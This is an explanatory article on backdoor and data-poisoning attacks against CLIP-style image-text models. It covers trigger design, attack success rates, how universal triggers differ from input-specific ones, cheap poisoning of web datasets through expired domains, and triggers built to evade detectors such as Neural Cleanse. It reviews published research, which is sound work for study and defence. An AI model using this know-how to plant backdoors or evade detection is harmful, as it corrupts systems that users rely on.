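# Universal backdoor triggers in contrastive image-text models

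## How CLIP matches images with text, and what a backdoor changes

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model that scores how well a picture fits a piece of text. OpenAI released it in January 2021, after training it on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Other groups have since built models with the same design, and the whole family is called contrastive image-text models. People use them to label photographs, to search image collections with a typed query, and as parts of larger systems. For example, the image generator Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to turn prompts into numbers.

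A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only when an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be a small patch in the corner of a photo, noise too faint to notice, a filter over the whole picture, or a word in a search query. The model works as expected on ordinary inputs, but when the trigger is present it returns the target, which is the class, caption or item the attacker chose in advance. For example, it might label a photo of a dog "banana". A trigger is universal if the same signal has this effect on nearly any input.

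### Two encoders, one space

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder $f$ turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, and the text encoder $g$ does the same with a text $t$. The usual word for such a list, or vector, is an embedding. In the models OpenAI released it has between 512 and 1,024 entries. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so it makes sense to ask how close a picture lies to a sentence. CLIP measures this by cosine similarity:

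$$s(x,t)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t)\|}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

With untrained encoders these angles mean nothing. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on large batches of captioned images. Suppose a batch holds $B$ images, each with its caption. The training program computes the similarity of every image with every caption, $B \times B$ numbers in all, of which only $B$ belong to real pairs. It then adjusts both encoders to lower the symmetric contrastive loss:

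$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2B}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the $i$-th image and the $j$-th caption, so $s_{ii}$ belongs to a real pair. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that training adjusts along with the encoders. Dividing by a small $\tau$ stretches the differences between similarities. Each fraction is a softmax, which turns a set of scores into shares that add up to one. The first sum treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the $B$ captions as options. The second treats each caption as the question and the images as options, which is why the loss is called symmetric. The loss approaches zero as the real partner's share approaches one. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image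 was compared with 32,767 wrong captions. A model that gave all pairs the same similarity would have a loss of $\ln 32{,}768$, about 10.4.

Any image feature that helps single out the matching caption lowers the loss in this formula, even if it is unrelated to what the picture shows. If a checkered patch appears in the training data only beside captions about bananas, it is a very reliable feature of this kind. Carlini and Terzis (2021) pointed out in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that training can bring the embeddings of a patched image and a banana caption together by moving either one or both. This complicates the attack, because the image's embedding has to move for patched images to be matched with the wrong text.

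### From similarities to answers

A trained CLIP has no built-in list of classes. In zero-shot classification the user supplies one, by writing a short text (a prompt) such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, and the model returns the class whose text embedding lies closest to the image's. "Zero-shot" refers to the absence of labelled examples from the task. In the notation above, and following Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, the probability of class $c$ out of $K$ classes is

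$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{s(x,t_c)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s(x,t_k)/\tau}}$$

where $t_k$ is the prompt for class $k$. The same formula applies to an image with a trigger. The attacker's aim is simply that the target's term should come out largest.

Suppose a photo has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.22 with "a photo of a banana". Both similarities are low, corresponding to angles of about 74 and 77 degrees. But Radford and colleagues let the multiplier $1/\tau$ grow as large as 100, which would turn the scores into 28 and 22. A softmax over the two captions then gives "dog" a probability of about 99.8%.

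$$\frac{e^{28}}{e^{28}+e^{22}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-6}}\approx 0.9975$$

or 99.75%. Without the multiplier it would get 51.5%.

So the 99.75% sounds a good deal safer than it is. Suppose a trigger raises the banana similarity from 0.22 to 0.30 and leaves "dog" where it was: "banana" now gets 88%. At 0.34 it gets 99.75%. To reverse the answer the trigger only has to overcome a gap of 0.06, and it can do that from both ends, pushing "dog" down a little while it pulls "banana" up. (The multiplier plays no part in the reversal, since it cannot change which similarity is larger. It makes the winner look certain, whichever one that is.)

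Retrieval uses the same similarities without a list of classes. The system ranks stored images by their similarity to the embedding of a text query, or ranks captions for a given image. A backdoor moves a target item up the ranking. The usual measure is the hit rate at $K$, the share of queries for which a target item appears in the top $K$ results. *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026), an audit of five published CLIP backdoors, also uses the mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the rank of the best-placed target item.

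A linear probe does not use the text encoder. The user freezes the image encoder, runs some labelled images through it, and trains a linear classifier on the embeddings. If the backdoor has moved all triggered images into one small region, the classifier will tend to put them in one class. But the attacker does not control the classes or the boundaries between them. Carlini and Terzis found that a trigger could work in zero-shot classification and fail with a linear probe on the same model, and they left the reason as an open question.

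A trigger's possible effects depend on which of CLIP's outputs a system reads: the image embedding, the text embedding or the similarity score. A patch on a photo cannot affect a system that reads only text embeddings. Xiang and colleagues mark such combinations of trigger and system as not applicable rather than scoring them as zero, which seems right, since a zero would suggest that the attack had been tried and had failed.

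### Measuring a backdoor

Two percentages describe nearly every attack. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs for which the model returns the target:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i')=y^{*}\right]$$

where $x_i'$ is the $i$-th of $n$ test images with the trigger added, $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $y^{*}$ is the target, and the bracket counts 1 when the two agree and 0 when they don't. The attacker wants both figures high, because few people would adopt a model that had become visibly worse at its job. For attacks through the training data there is a third figure, the poisoning rate. With $M$ altered training pairs and $N$ clean ones, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, define it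 as $M/(M+N)$.

Clean accuracy and ASR both need a baseline. Huang and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on about 2.3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, a public set of captioned web images. Nearly all of their poisoned models had a clean accuracy of only 15 to 17% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, mostly because the training set was so small. Measuring how much the poison lowered accuracy requires a comparison with an unpoisoned model trained in the same way. ASR can also be above zero without a backdoor. When Xiang and colleagues ran the attack test on clean encoders using CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the prediction still matched the target class for about 10% of images, roughly what one would expect if a tenth of the images show that class anyway.

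Targeted poisoning differs from a backdoor in that the attacker wants one particular image misclassified and uses no trigger. Carlini and Terzis, who carried out the first attacks of both kinds on CLIP-style models, describe a single difference in the poisoned data. In targeted poisoning, every poisoned pair contains the same picture, with various captions about the target. In a backdoor, the pictures vary too and only the patch recurs, so training ties the patch to the target. Targeted poisoning needs far fewer poisoned pairs. Three among three million gave a 40% chance of success, while their backdoor took about a hundred times as many. With only one image to test, they trained 32 models and counted how many misclassified it as intended, so the 40% is a share of models, whereas an ASR is a share of images.

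### Three ways in

The weakest attacker can only add examples to data that someone else will train on. Web-scale datasets are vulnerable to this because nobody reviews them by hand. In Carlini and Terzis's version, the attacker chooses the image and caption of a small number of pairs but doesn't control the training program or what the user does with the finished model. At the poisoning rates required by earlier attacks on ordinary classifiers, an attacker would have had to alter a million images in CLIP's training set. Carlini and Terzis thought this unrealistic, so they limited themselves to 100 to 10,000 times fewer.

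*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an attacker could get even that many images into a real dataset. Datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures later. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone can buy them and serve different pictures from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have taken over 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60. Unlike the 2021 attacker, this one cannot change the captions, which are fixed in the published list, but can buy domains whose captions already suit the target. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack like this on a web-scale dataset. After they warned the maintainers of ten vulnerable datasets, six adopted integrity checks, which let a downloader detect that a picture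 has changed.

A model may acquire something like a backdoor without an attacker. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures in their copy of Conceptual Captions, all with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. They searched for a trigger in two models, one of their own and one released by the open-source project OpenCLIP. They report recovering the cake trigger from both, with an ASR on ImageNet photos of 92% and 99% respectively. These rates alone don't establish that the models had learned a backdoor, because the search method was adapted from Neural Cleanse, and methods of this type can also find noise that fools an untampered model, as Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) note in *CLIP-Inspector*. Still, the 798 copies of the caption make up about 0.03% of the data, a larger share than some deliberate attacks have needed.

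A more powerful attacker trains the model, or retrains a public one, and then offers the checkpoint (the file with the model's parameters) for download. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) assumes that this attacker controls the training data, the architecture, the parameters and every update during training. The important advantage over data poisoning is that the attacker also chooses the loss, and can add terms that pull triggered images together or make the backdoor harder to remove. The attacker no longer controls the model once a user downloads it, and the user may fine-tune it (train it further on other data). This can gradually erase the backdoor, so *BadCLIP++* counts resistance to forgetting among the attacker's goals.

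The remaining route leaves both encoders as OpenAI published them. Prompt learning adapts CLIP to a task by replacing the hand-written words around a class name ("a photo of a") with learned context vectors. It needs little data, and an organisation without the expertise can hand the work to an outside provider. In *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023), that provider is the attacker. (A different attack on CLIP, the forerunner of BadCLIP++, has the same name.) The attacker knows CLIP's parameters, has 16 training images per class, and controls both the learned prompts and the trigger. Bai and colleagues also consider an attacker who lacks images from the customer's task and has only other classes from the same dataset, a different dataset, or pictures from a different domain.

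The context vectors come from a small network that takes the image's embedding as input. A trigger in the photo can therefore change the text embeddings too, even though neither encoder has been altered. Jindal and colleagues, who study how a customer might check what the provider sends back, see this as the main difficulty, because many detection methods look for signs of damage in the encoders.

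## One trigger for every image, or a different one for each

"Every image has a trigger" can mean two things. Either one trigger works on all images, or each image has a trigger of its own, which may be useless on the next. Logicians separate the two by the order of the quantifiers ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for every"):

$$\exists\,\delta\;\;\forall x:\;\hat{y}(B(x,\delta))=y^{*}\qquad\text{versus}\qquad\forall x\;\;\exists\,\delta_x:\;\hat{y}(B(x,\delta_x))=y^{*}$$

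$B(x,\delta)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger $\delta$ applied, and $\hat{y}$ and $y^{*}$ are the model's answer and the target, as before. A universal trigger satisfies the first statement, where the attacker fixes $\delta$ before knowing which images it will be applied to. In the second, the attacker can tailor the trigger $\delta_x$ to each image $x$.

No real trigger works on literally every image, so the first statement needs softening to "almost all":

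$$\Pr_{x}\left[\hat{y}(B(x,\delta))=y^{*}\right]\geq 1-\varepsilon$$

The ASR is an estimate of this probability, ideally over images that don't already show the target. There is no agreed value for $\varepsilon$, so it is a matter of judgment whether a trigger that works on half of images is universal, though one that works on 97% clearly is.

The second statement is much weaker, and even untampered models satisfy it. For nearly any photo, someone with access to the model can compute a little noise that changes its answer. A single noise pattern can even mislead an untampered model on many images. An input-specific backdoor also involves a rule that produces a trigger for any new image and a model trained to respond to those triggers.

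A single fixed trigger is not always universal. In a source-specific backdoor, which *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls a partial backdoor, all the altered images carry the same trigger, but it works only on one class. For example, a sticker might make a model classify stop signs as speed limit signs but have no effect on other signs.

A trigger that works on every image may still depend on where it is placed. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, planted a 3 × 3 black-and-grey square in the corner of small photos from CIFAR-10. When they moved the square by two or three pixels at test time, the ASR fell from 100% to below 50%. Mirroring the whole image before classification reduced it to about 1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The trigger in that model was effectively the square and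 its position together. Applying random transformations to the poisoned images during training made the backdoor much less sensitive to such changes.

### The gap that one trigger has to close

For CLIP, the condition for success is geometric. The triggered image's embedding must lie closer to the target's text than to the text of the image's true class $y$:

$$s(B(x,\delta),t_{y^{*}})>s(B(x,\delta),t_{y})$$

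The target must beat the other classes on the user's list too, but the true class usually has the largest head start. Call that head start $m(x)$, and call the trigger's effect on the difference between the two similarities $a(x)$:

$$m(x)=s(x,t_y)-s(x,t_{y^{*}})$$

$$a(x)=\left[s(B(x,\delta),t_{y^{*}})-s(B(x,\delta),t_y)\right]+m(x)$$

The condition then becomes $a(x)>m(x)$. (For the dog photo in the previous section, $m(x)$ was 0.06.)

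An input-specific trigger only has to close the gap for its own image. A universal trigger has to close gaps of very different sizes across photos, so a high average gain isn't enough. If five photos have gaps of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, and a trigger gains 0.07 on each, the gain is larger than the average gap but the trigger works on only three of them. In practice the gain also varies, because the encoder's response to a patch or to faint noise depends on the rest of the image.

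There is another way to satisfy the condition, and it is the one that training makes available. Suppose the poisoned encoder sends every triggered image to roughly the same unit vector $z$, whatever else is in the picture. Writing $w_c$ for the text embedding of class $c$, scaled to length one, the condition becomes

$$z\cdot(w_{y^{*}}-w_c)>0\quad\text{for every }c\neq y^{*}$$

and $x$ has dropped out of it. The original gap no longer matters, because the trigger has overridden the content of the picture instead of outweighing it. Real backdoors presumably fall somewhere between the two extremes, but this is why an attacker who controls training has an interest in pulling triggered images together.

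### A trigger that fails on the next image

A universal trigger is convenient for attackers, but it also helps defenders, which is the main reason an attacker might want something else. A defender who has some clean images can search for one pattern that sends all of them to the same class, and a fixed trigger is such a pattern. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) therefore aims for a backdoor in which each image has its own trigger that fails on other images. The attack targets ordinary image classifiers and assumes the attacker controls the whole training process.

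The triggers come from a second neural network, the generator $G$, which takes an image and returns a pattern for it. A mask $m$ determines where and how strongly the pattern shows:

$$B(x,(m,p))=x\odot(1-m)+p\odot m$$

Here $p$ is the pattern and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The pattern replaces the original pixel where the mask $m$ is 1 and leaves it unchanged where $m$ is 0. In BadNets, the original patch attack from 2017, $m$ and $p$ are the same for every image.

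Left to itself, the generator has no reason to vary its output. One pattern for all images would do the job, and the attack would collapse into BadNets. Nguyen and Tran prevent this with a diversity loss, which training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}=\frac{\|x-x'\|}{\|G(x)-G(x')\|}$$

The loss divides the distance between two images by the distance between their patterns, so it becomes very large when two different images get nearly the same pattern.

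Triggers that look different could still be interchangeable, so the cross-trigger test uses an image $x$ carrying a trigger generated from another image $x'$. During training, the classifier has to output the attacker's target for an image with its own trigger, and the true class for an image with another image's trigger. It therefore has to learn whether a trigger matches the image it is on.

Nguyen and Tran tested the result on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photos (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), using images that neither network had seen in training.

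| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR, own trigger | Accuracy with a borrowed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| GTSRB | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

The last column gives the share of images that kept their true label, so high figures mean the borrowed triggers failed. They still had some effect on CIFAR-10, where a borrowed trigger lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points and could have produced the target on at most 12% of the images.

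Nguyen and Tran tested the method on CIFAR-10 with parts of it removed. Without the diversity loss, the generator gave every image the same pattern. The classifier then had to return both the true class and the target for the same input, so all three accuracies stayed at 10%, no better than guessing. Without either ingredient, the model behaved like BadNets.

With the diversity loss but without cross-trigger training, the attack still succeeded, but accuracy on images carrying another image's trigger fell to about 10%. The triggers varied from image to image, yet nearly any of them worked on nearly any image. Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for a single shared trigger, easily detected this model, with an anomaly score of 9.43, where anything above 2 counts as suspicious. Whether a backdoor is universal therefore depends on how the model responds when a trigger appears on the wrong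 image, not on how varied the triggers look.

That makes the cross-trigger test a good working definition. Its result can be written as a success rate:

$$C=\Pr_{x\neq x'}\left[\hat{y}(B(x,G(x')))=y^{*}\right]$$

If $G$ always returns the same trigger, borrowing makes no difference, so $C$ equals the ordinary ASR. If each trigger works only on its own image, $C$ is close to zero. $C$ can also fall anywhere in between.

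Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder*, test whether a trigger made for one image works on another. They mark an image with a visible feature, for example by colouring its own edges, then pass it through a network that removes all but faint traces of the marking. These traces are the trigger. On a 200-class part of ImageNet and on a set of celebrity faces, the ASR was about 99.8% with an image's own trigger and between 0.08% and 1.52% with one from a different image, so the triggers are clearly input-specific.

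### Two awkward cases

WaNet is harder to place. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, use a slight warp of the whole picture as the trigger, as if someone had printed the photo on rubber and stretched it a little here and there. A warping field $M$ specifies, for each point of the new image, where in the old image to take the colour from:

$$B(x)=\mathcal{W}(x,M)$$

The attacker chooses $M$ once and uses it for every image. But the warp only moves pixels that are already there, so its visible effect depends on the picture. It changes almost nothing in a patch of plain blue sky but a good deal along the edge of a roof. The pixel difference between the warped image and the original therefore differs from image to image.

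The literature is inconsistent about whether WaNet uses one trigger or many. Wang and colleagues list it among the attacks with fixed triggers in their introduction and among the dynamic ones in their review of earlier work. By the order of the quantifiers, the trigger is universal, because a single warp $M$ is chosen in advance and works on almost all images. The cross-trigger test gives the same answer if the warp is what gets transferred between images, since the attacker applies the same warp to every image. Copying the changed pixels from one photo to another would test something the attacker never does.

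Nguyen and Tran found that classifiers trained in the usual way on warped images learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, which made them easy for Neural Cleanse to detect. So they added a "noise mode" to the training, in which images with a randomly altered warp keep their true label. On CIFAR-10, the chosen warp then had an ASR of 99.55%, while accuracy under random warps was 93.55%, close to the clean accuracy of 94.15%. This resembles cross-trigger training but tests something else, whether other warps activate the backdoor. A backdoor that responds to only one warp is still universal in the sense used here if that warp works on every image.

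The sample-specific backdoor attack (SSBA) in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) is hard to classify for the opposite reason. It uses a network made for steganography, the hiding of messages in pictures, to encode a short string, such as the name of the target class, as faint noise spread over an image. The noise is different for each image, but the hidden string is the same, and the poisoned classifier learns to connect the string with the target.

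Li and colleagues define an attack as sample-specific if and only if no two images have the same trigger. This definition doesn't require a trigger to fail on other images, and Nguyen and Tran's experiment without cross-trigger training shows that a trigger can be unique to one image and still work on others. Ma and colleagues describe SSBA's triggers as impossible to reuse. Wang and colleagues write that a trigger from one image can still work on another, though the rates they report for moved triggers are for their own attack, not SSBA. SSBA is certainly input-dependent, but it is disputed whether it is also input-specific in the stricter sense that its triggers fail on other images, and the shared string makes it plausible that it isn't.

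### The same comparison on CLIP

All of these experiments used ordinary classifiers. When Liang and colleagues tested BadCLIP++, they also tried several older triggers on a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. They altered 1,500 of 500,000 image-caption pairs (0.3%), with "banana" as the target. The table gives the zero-shot ASR on ImageNet and three variants of it: sketches, a newly collected set of photos (V2), and photos that classifiers find difficult (A).

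| Attack | What the triggered images share | ImageNet | Sketch | V2 | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | the same patch | 97.00% | 97.70% | 97.32% | 99.43% |
| WaNet | the same warp | 98.37% | 86.52% | 96.52% | 98.34% |
| SSBA | a hidden string, in different noise | 50.28% | 56.22% | 55.31% | 58.96% |

The table isn't enough to show that universal triggers work better in general, though there is a reason to expect that they would. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, few training examples contain the trigger, and a patch that is identical in every poisoned image should be easier to learn than a message encoded as different noise in each one.

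BadNets and SSBA differ in much more than whether the trigger varies between images. BadNets uses a visible patch and SSBA uses noise designed to be imperceptible, so SSBA's weak signal could explain the gap just as well. Li and colleagues also tested SSBA with 10% of the training data poisoned, more than thirty times the rate in the CLIP experiment. If Wang and colleagues are right about SSBA, it doesn't properly represent input-specific triggers.

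Attacks without sample-specific triggers can also perform poorly. MABA and VLTrojan, which Liang and colleagues describe as using "domain-agnostic" and "transferable" triggers, had ASRs of 33.49% and 2.69% in the same test. The gap also depends on how the model is evaluated. With a linear probe trained on ImageNet, the patch succeeded on 0.19% of images, and WaNet and SSBA succeeded on none.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is Nguyen and Tran's experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained the same kind of generator with and without the requirement that triggers fail on other images, and the ASR was the same. However, their attacker also controlled the training and had only ten classes to handle. Wang and colleagues, whose attacker can only alter data, still had an ASR of about 94% on their ImageNet classes with 1% of the data poisoned. Repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment on a contrastive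 model, with trigger strength and poisoning rate held equal, would settle the matter for CLIP.

### Every target instead of every image

"Universal" has a second meaning in this literature, and it is easy to confuse with the first. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, apply the word to a backdoor that can send any image to any class the attacker likes. There is one trigger per target class, so a 1,000-class model has 1,000 triggers:

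$$\forall y^{*}\;\;\exists\,\delta_{y^{*}}\;\;\forall x:\;\hat{y}(B(x,\delta_{y^{*}}))=y^{*}$$

Here too, "almost all" replaces the last "all". Each of these triggers is also meant to be universal in the first sense, since its pattern depends on the target and not the photo.

Using a different trigger for each target could require too many poisoned images. If a single target takes hundreds, a thousand targets would take more than a tenth of ImageNet. Schneider and colleagues reduce the number needed by giving similar classes similar triggers. They use an existing model to describe each class by 30 yes-or-no features, and the trigger is a patch of black and white squares that encodes the answers. The triggers for two breeds of dog will share most of their squares, so poisoned examples for one breed help the model learn the trigger for the other.

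One experiment tested this sharing directly by giving each of 100 ImageNet classes a single poisoned image and then adding more and more poison to the other 900. The attack success rate for the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%. With random patches, which by design have no squares in common, the extra poison didn't help at all. A defender who carefully vets the images of one sensitive class would therefore gain little if the rest of the dataset is open to tampering.

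The abstract reports control of models "with up to 6000 classes" with 0.15% of the data poisoned, which slightly overstates the result for the largest model. With 12,000 poisoned images in each dataset, the attack success rate averaged over all targets was 99.73% for 2,000 classes, 91.75% for 4,000 and 47.31% for 6,000. The last figure is still remarkable, because the attack used only two poisoned images per class and random patches achieved 0.02%, about the rate expected from guessing. On the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, poisoning 0.16% of the data gave a success rate of 80.1%.

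*IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces those plainly visible patches with faint noise, again using one pattern per target. It arranges the classes in a network based on their similarity. A graph neural network (a model that passes information between linked items) then generates all the patterns together, so that related classes get related noise. One loss term limits how visible the noise is, and another rewards patterns that already push a clean model towards the target.

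The abstract gives an ASR of "up to 91.3%" and poisoning rates "as low as 0.16%", but these figures come from different models. The ASR was 72.0% with 0.16% of the data poisoned and 91.3% with 0.62% poisoned. At the lower rate, a faint version of Schneider and colleagues' trigger, blended over the whole image, reached only 0.4%, while their visible patch reached 80.1%, higher than IU. The ASR also varied by target class. It was at least 90% for 814 of the 1,000 classes and below 50% for 45.

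Lin and colleagues offer a theory of when such a trigger works, and it runs into the problem of varied images. They take the average shift $v$ that a trigger causes in the classifier's internal features and calculate how far it favours the target over each rival class $k$:

$$\Delta_k=(w_{y^{*}}-w_k)\cdot v$$

Here $w_k$ is the classifier's weight vector for class $k$, which plays the role of a text embedding in CLIP. Their "trigger separability index" is the mean of $\Delta_k$ over the rivals divided by its standard deviation. It roughly tracks the attack's success. With the links between classes removed, the index was 2.69 and the ASR was 15.1%. With the links in place, the index was 6.19 and the ASR was 91.3%.

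But they also derive a lower bound on the ASR from the index, $1-(K-1)\,e^{-\mathrm{TSI}^2/2}$ for $K$ classes. For an index of 6.19 and 1,000 classes, the bound is more than 99.99%, well above the measured rate. Averaging over strong and weak targets may explain some of the gap. The formula also leaves out the true class's head start and the variation between images, both of which the condition for CLIP includes. Averaging the shift removes that variation, so a trigger can move the average image toward the target and still fail on many individual images.

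Both attacks target image classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Schneider and colleagues use CLIP only to describe the classes of the larger datasets, and they leave the effect on CLIP models fine-tuned on poisoned data to further research. Extending the idea to CLIP would not be straightforward, because CLIP's users write their own class descriptions, often long after the attacker has finished. A backdoor that reached "every target" would therefore have to work for texts the attacker had never seen.

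## A fixed patch planted with a few hundred poisoned images

The first published backdoor in a CLIP-style model had one target and one trigger, a small checkerboard in the corner of a photo. Carlini and Terzis borrowed the patch from BadNets and wrote that the attack needed "no new technical ideas". Surprisingly, it took only a few hundred poisoned images.

The attacker adds a set of poisoned pairs to the training data:

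$$\mathcal{P}=\{(B(x_i,\delta),\,c_i)\}$$

Each $x_i$ is a different ordinary photo, $\delta$ is the same patch every time, and each $c_i$ is a caption about the target. Carlini and Terzis found these captions by searching the training data for the target's name. The search is crude, and for "basketball" it also finds a caption about a basketball hoop on the side of a house. But most of the captions it finds are about the target, which is good enough for the attack.

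### Why the patch is what the model learns

Suppose the target is "banana", and three of the poisoned photos show a dog, a bridge and a wedding. The encoder could match the first photo with its banana caption by treating dogs as a sign of bananas, but this would raise the loss far more often than it lowered it, because the dataset also contains thousands of photos of dogs with captions about dogs. The same is true of bridges and weddings. The patch is the only thing the poisoned photos have in common, and it doesn't appear elsewhere in the dataset with conflicting captions.

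In *CleanCLIP*, a paper on removing such backdoors, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) also put the patch only on photos whose captions already mentioned a banana, and left the captions unchanged. The bananas already explained these captions, so the model didn't need the patch to match them to the photos. With 1,500 poisoned pairs among three million, this version had an ASR of 83.58%, against 99.94% for a patch on randomly chosen photos with swapped captions. The mismatch between photo and caption therefore helps the attacker, but the model learns the patch even without a mismatch.

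The poisoned pairs also use many different captions, so that training changes the image encoder rather than the text encoder. If every pair had the same caption, training could fit much of the poisoned data by moving that caption's embedding. With many captions, it would have to move each embedding, and Carlini and Terzis argue that changing the image encoder is then simpler. They make this argument for targeted poisoning, where a single image is paired with the whole set of captions, but it also applies to a backdoor, because learning one rule about the patch replaces hundreds of separate changes to caption embeddings.

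The text side is also harder to change because the captions came from the training set, where each is still paired with its original image. Moving a banana caption towards a patched photo of a bridge would pull it away from the photos of real bananas it also has to match.

All of this is an argument from simplicity, and none of the ablations (experiments that change one ingredient at a time) in the main text varies the captions. Carlini and Terzis say they confirmed that an attack on the text encoder is also possible.

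### One pair in ten thousand

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the three million pairs of Conceptual Captions. A poisoned model can serve many targeted attacks at once, because each concerns its own picture, but in their set-up it holds only one backdoor. They therefore trained 32 models for each of three poisoning rates. At roughly 100 hours of GPU time per model, that comes to nearly 10,000 hours. (The text gives the lowest rate as 0.0005%, or 15 images. The plotted results start at 150 images, which is 0.005%, so a zero has probably slipped in.)

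The patch was 16 pixels wide on photos 224 pixels wide, and it sat in the upper left corner in both training and testing. With 0.01% of the data poisoned, about 300 images, the zero-shot attack success rate was around 50%. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than a clean one.

An ASR of 50% is too low to count as working on "nearly any input". The 99.94% that Bansal and colleagues measured does count as universal, but they used five times as many poisoned images. The difference can't all be attributed to the extra images, because their captions also followed the pattern "a photo of a banana", which is close to the prompts that zero-shot classification uses, whereas Carlini and Terzis deliberately avoided relying on knowledge of the prompts.

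### Measuring how alike the triggered images become

Repeating 32 training runs for every patch size and every dataset size would have cost too much. For the remaining experiments Carlini and Terzis switched to a steadier measure, the backdoor z-score, which let them manage with eight models per setting. It ignores captions and classes altogether and asks how similar two triggered images are to each other. Write $r(u,v)$ for the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two images $u$ and $v$, and $u'$ and $v'$ for the same images with the patch. The definition, as printed, is

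$$z=\frac{\operatorname{mean}[r(u',v')]-\operatorname{mean}[r(u,v)]}{\operatorname{Var}[r(u,v)]}$$

In a model with 0.01% of its data poisoned, two random clean images had a similarity of about 0.1, and two triggered images about 0.78. Carlini and Terzis describe the second figure as five standard deviations above the first. The difference is 0.68, so one standard deviation must be about 0.136, and the variance, its square, about 0.0185. Dividing by the variance, as the formula requires, gives

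$$\frac{0.78-0.10}{0.0185}\approx 37$$

The largest z-score in the paper's text is 5.9, far below that. The printed formula is evidently a mistake, and the reported scores divide by the standard deviation, as z-scores normally do.

The 0.78 also tells us something about the geometry from the previous section, where an ideal trigger sent every image to the same unit vector $z$ (a vector, not the score). Let $\mu$ be the average of all the triggered embeddings, each scaled to length one. The mean similarity between two independently chosen triggered images equals $\|\mu\|^2$, and the average cosine between a triggered image and the direction of $\mu$ equals $\|\mu\|$. That makes it

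$$\sqrt{0.78}\approx 0.88$$

or an angle of about 28 degrees. For clean images the same calculation gives 0.32, about 72 degrees. The patch has therefore gathered the images into a fairly narrow cone, though not a single point, and the rest of the photo still has some say in where each one lands.

The z-score is best read as a measure of how strongly the patch controls an image's embedding, and a high score is compatible with a mediocre ASR. Carlini and Terzis write that the z-score "directly measures attack success rate", and they support this with a plot in which the chance that two images belong to the same class rises exponentially with their similarity. This is a good reason to expect that triggered images will tend to be classified alike, but not necessarily as the attacker's target. At the poisoning rate that produced the 0.78, only about half of the triggered images were classified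 as the target. A tight cluster lying across the border between "banana" and a neighbouring class would produce numbers like these.

Bansal and colleagues measured something slightly different, the distance between an image and its own triggered copy:

$$d=2-2\,r(x,x')$$

In a clean model, the average distance between an image's embeddings with and without the trigger was 0.4, a cosine similarity of 0.80. The trigger was noise blended over the whole picture, and it mostly had little effect on a clean encoder. In the poisoned model, the distance was 1.62, a similarity of 0.19. Two unrelated photos had a similarity of about 0.1 in Carlini and Terzis's model, so an image with the trigger was hardly more similar to its original than to an unrelated photo. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the model attends only to the trigger and disregards the image's true class. "Only" is a little strong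 for a claim based on an average, but it can't be far off, given this trigger's ASR of 99.45%.

### Where the patch goes, and how big it is

Carlini and Terzis expected a patch in a fixed position to work better than one that moved around, since it would be easier to learn. With 75 poisoned images, a patch that was always in the upper left corner did work better, giving a z-score of 2.5 compared with almost zero for patches at random positions.

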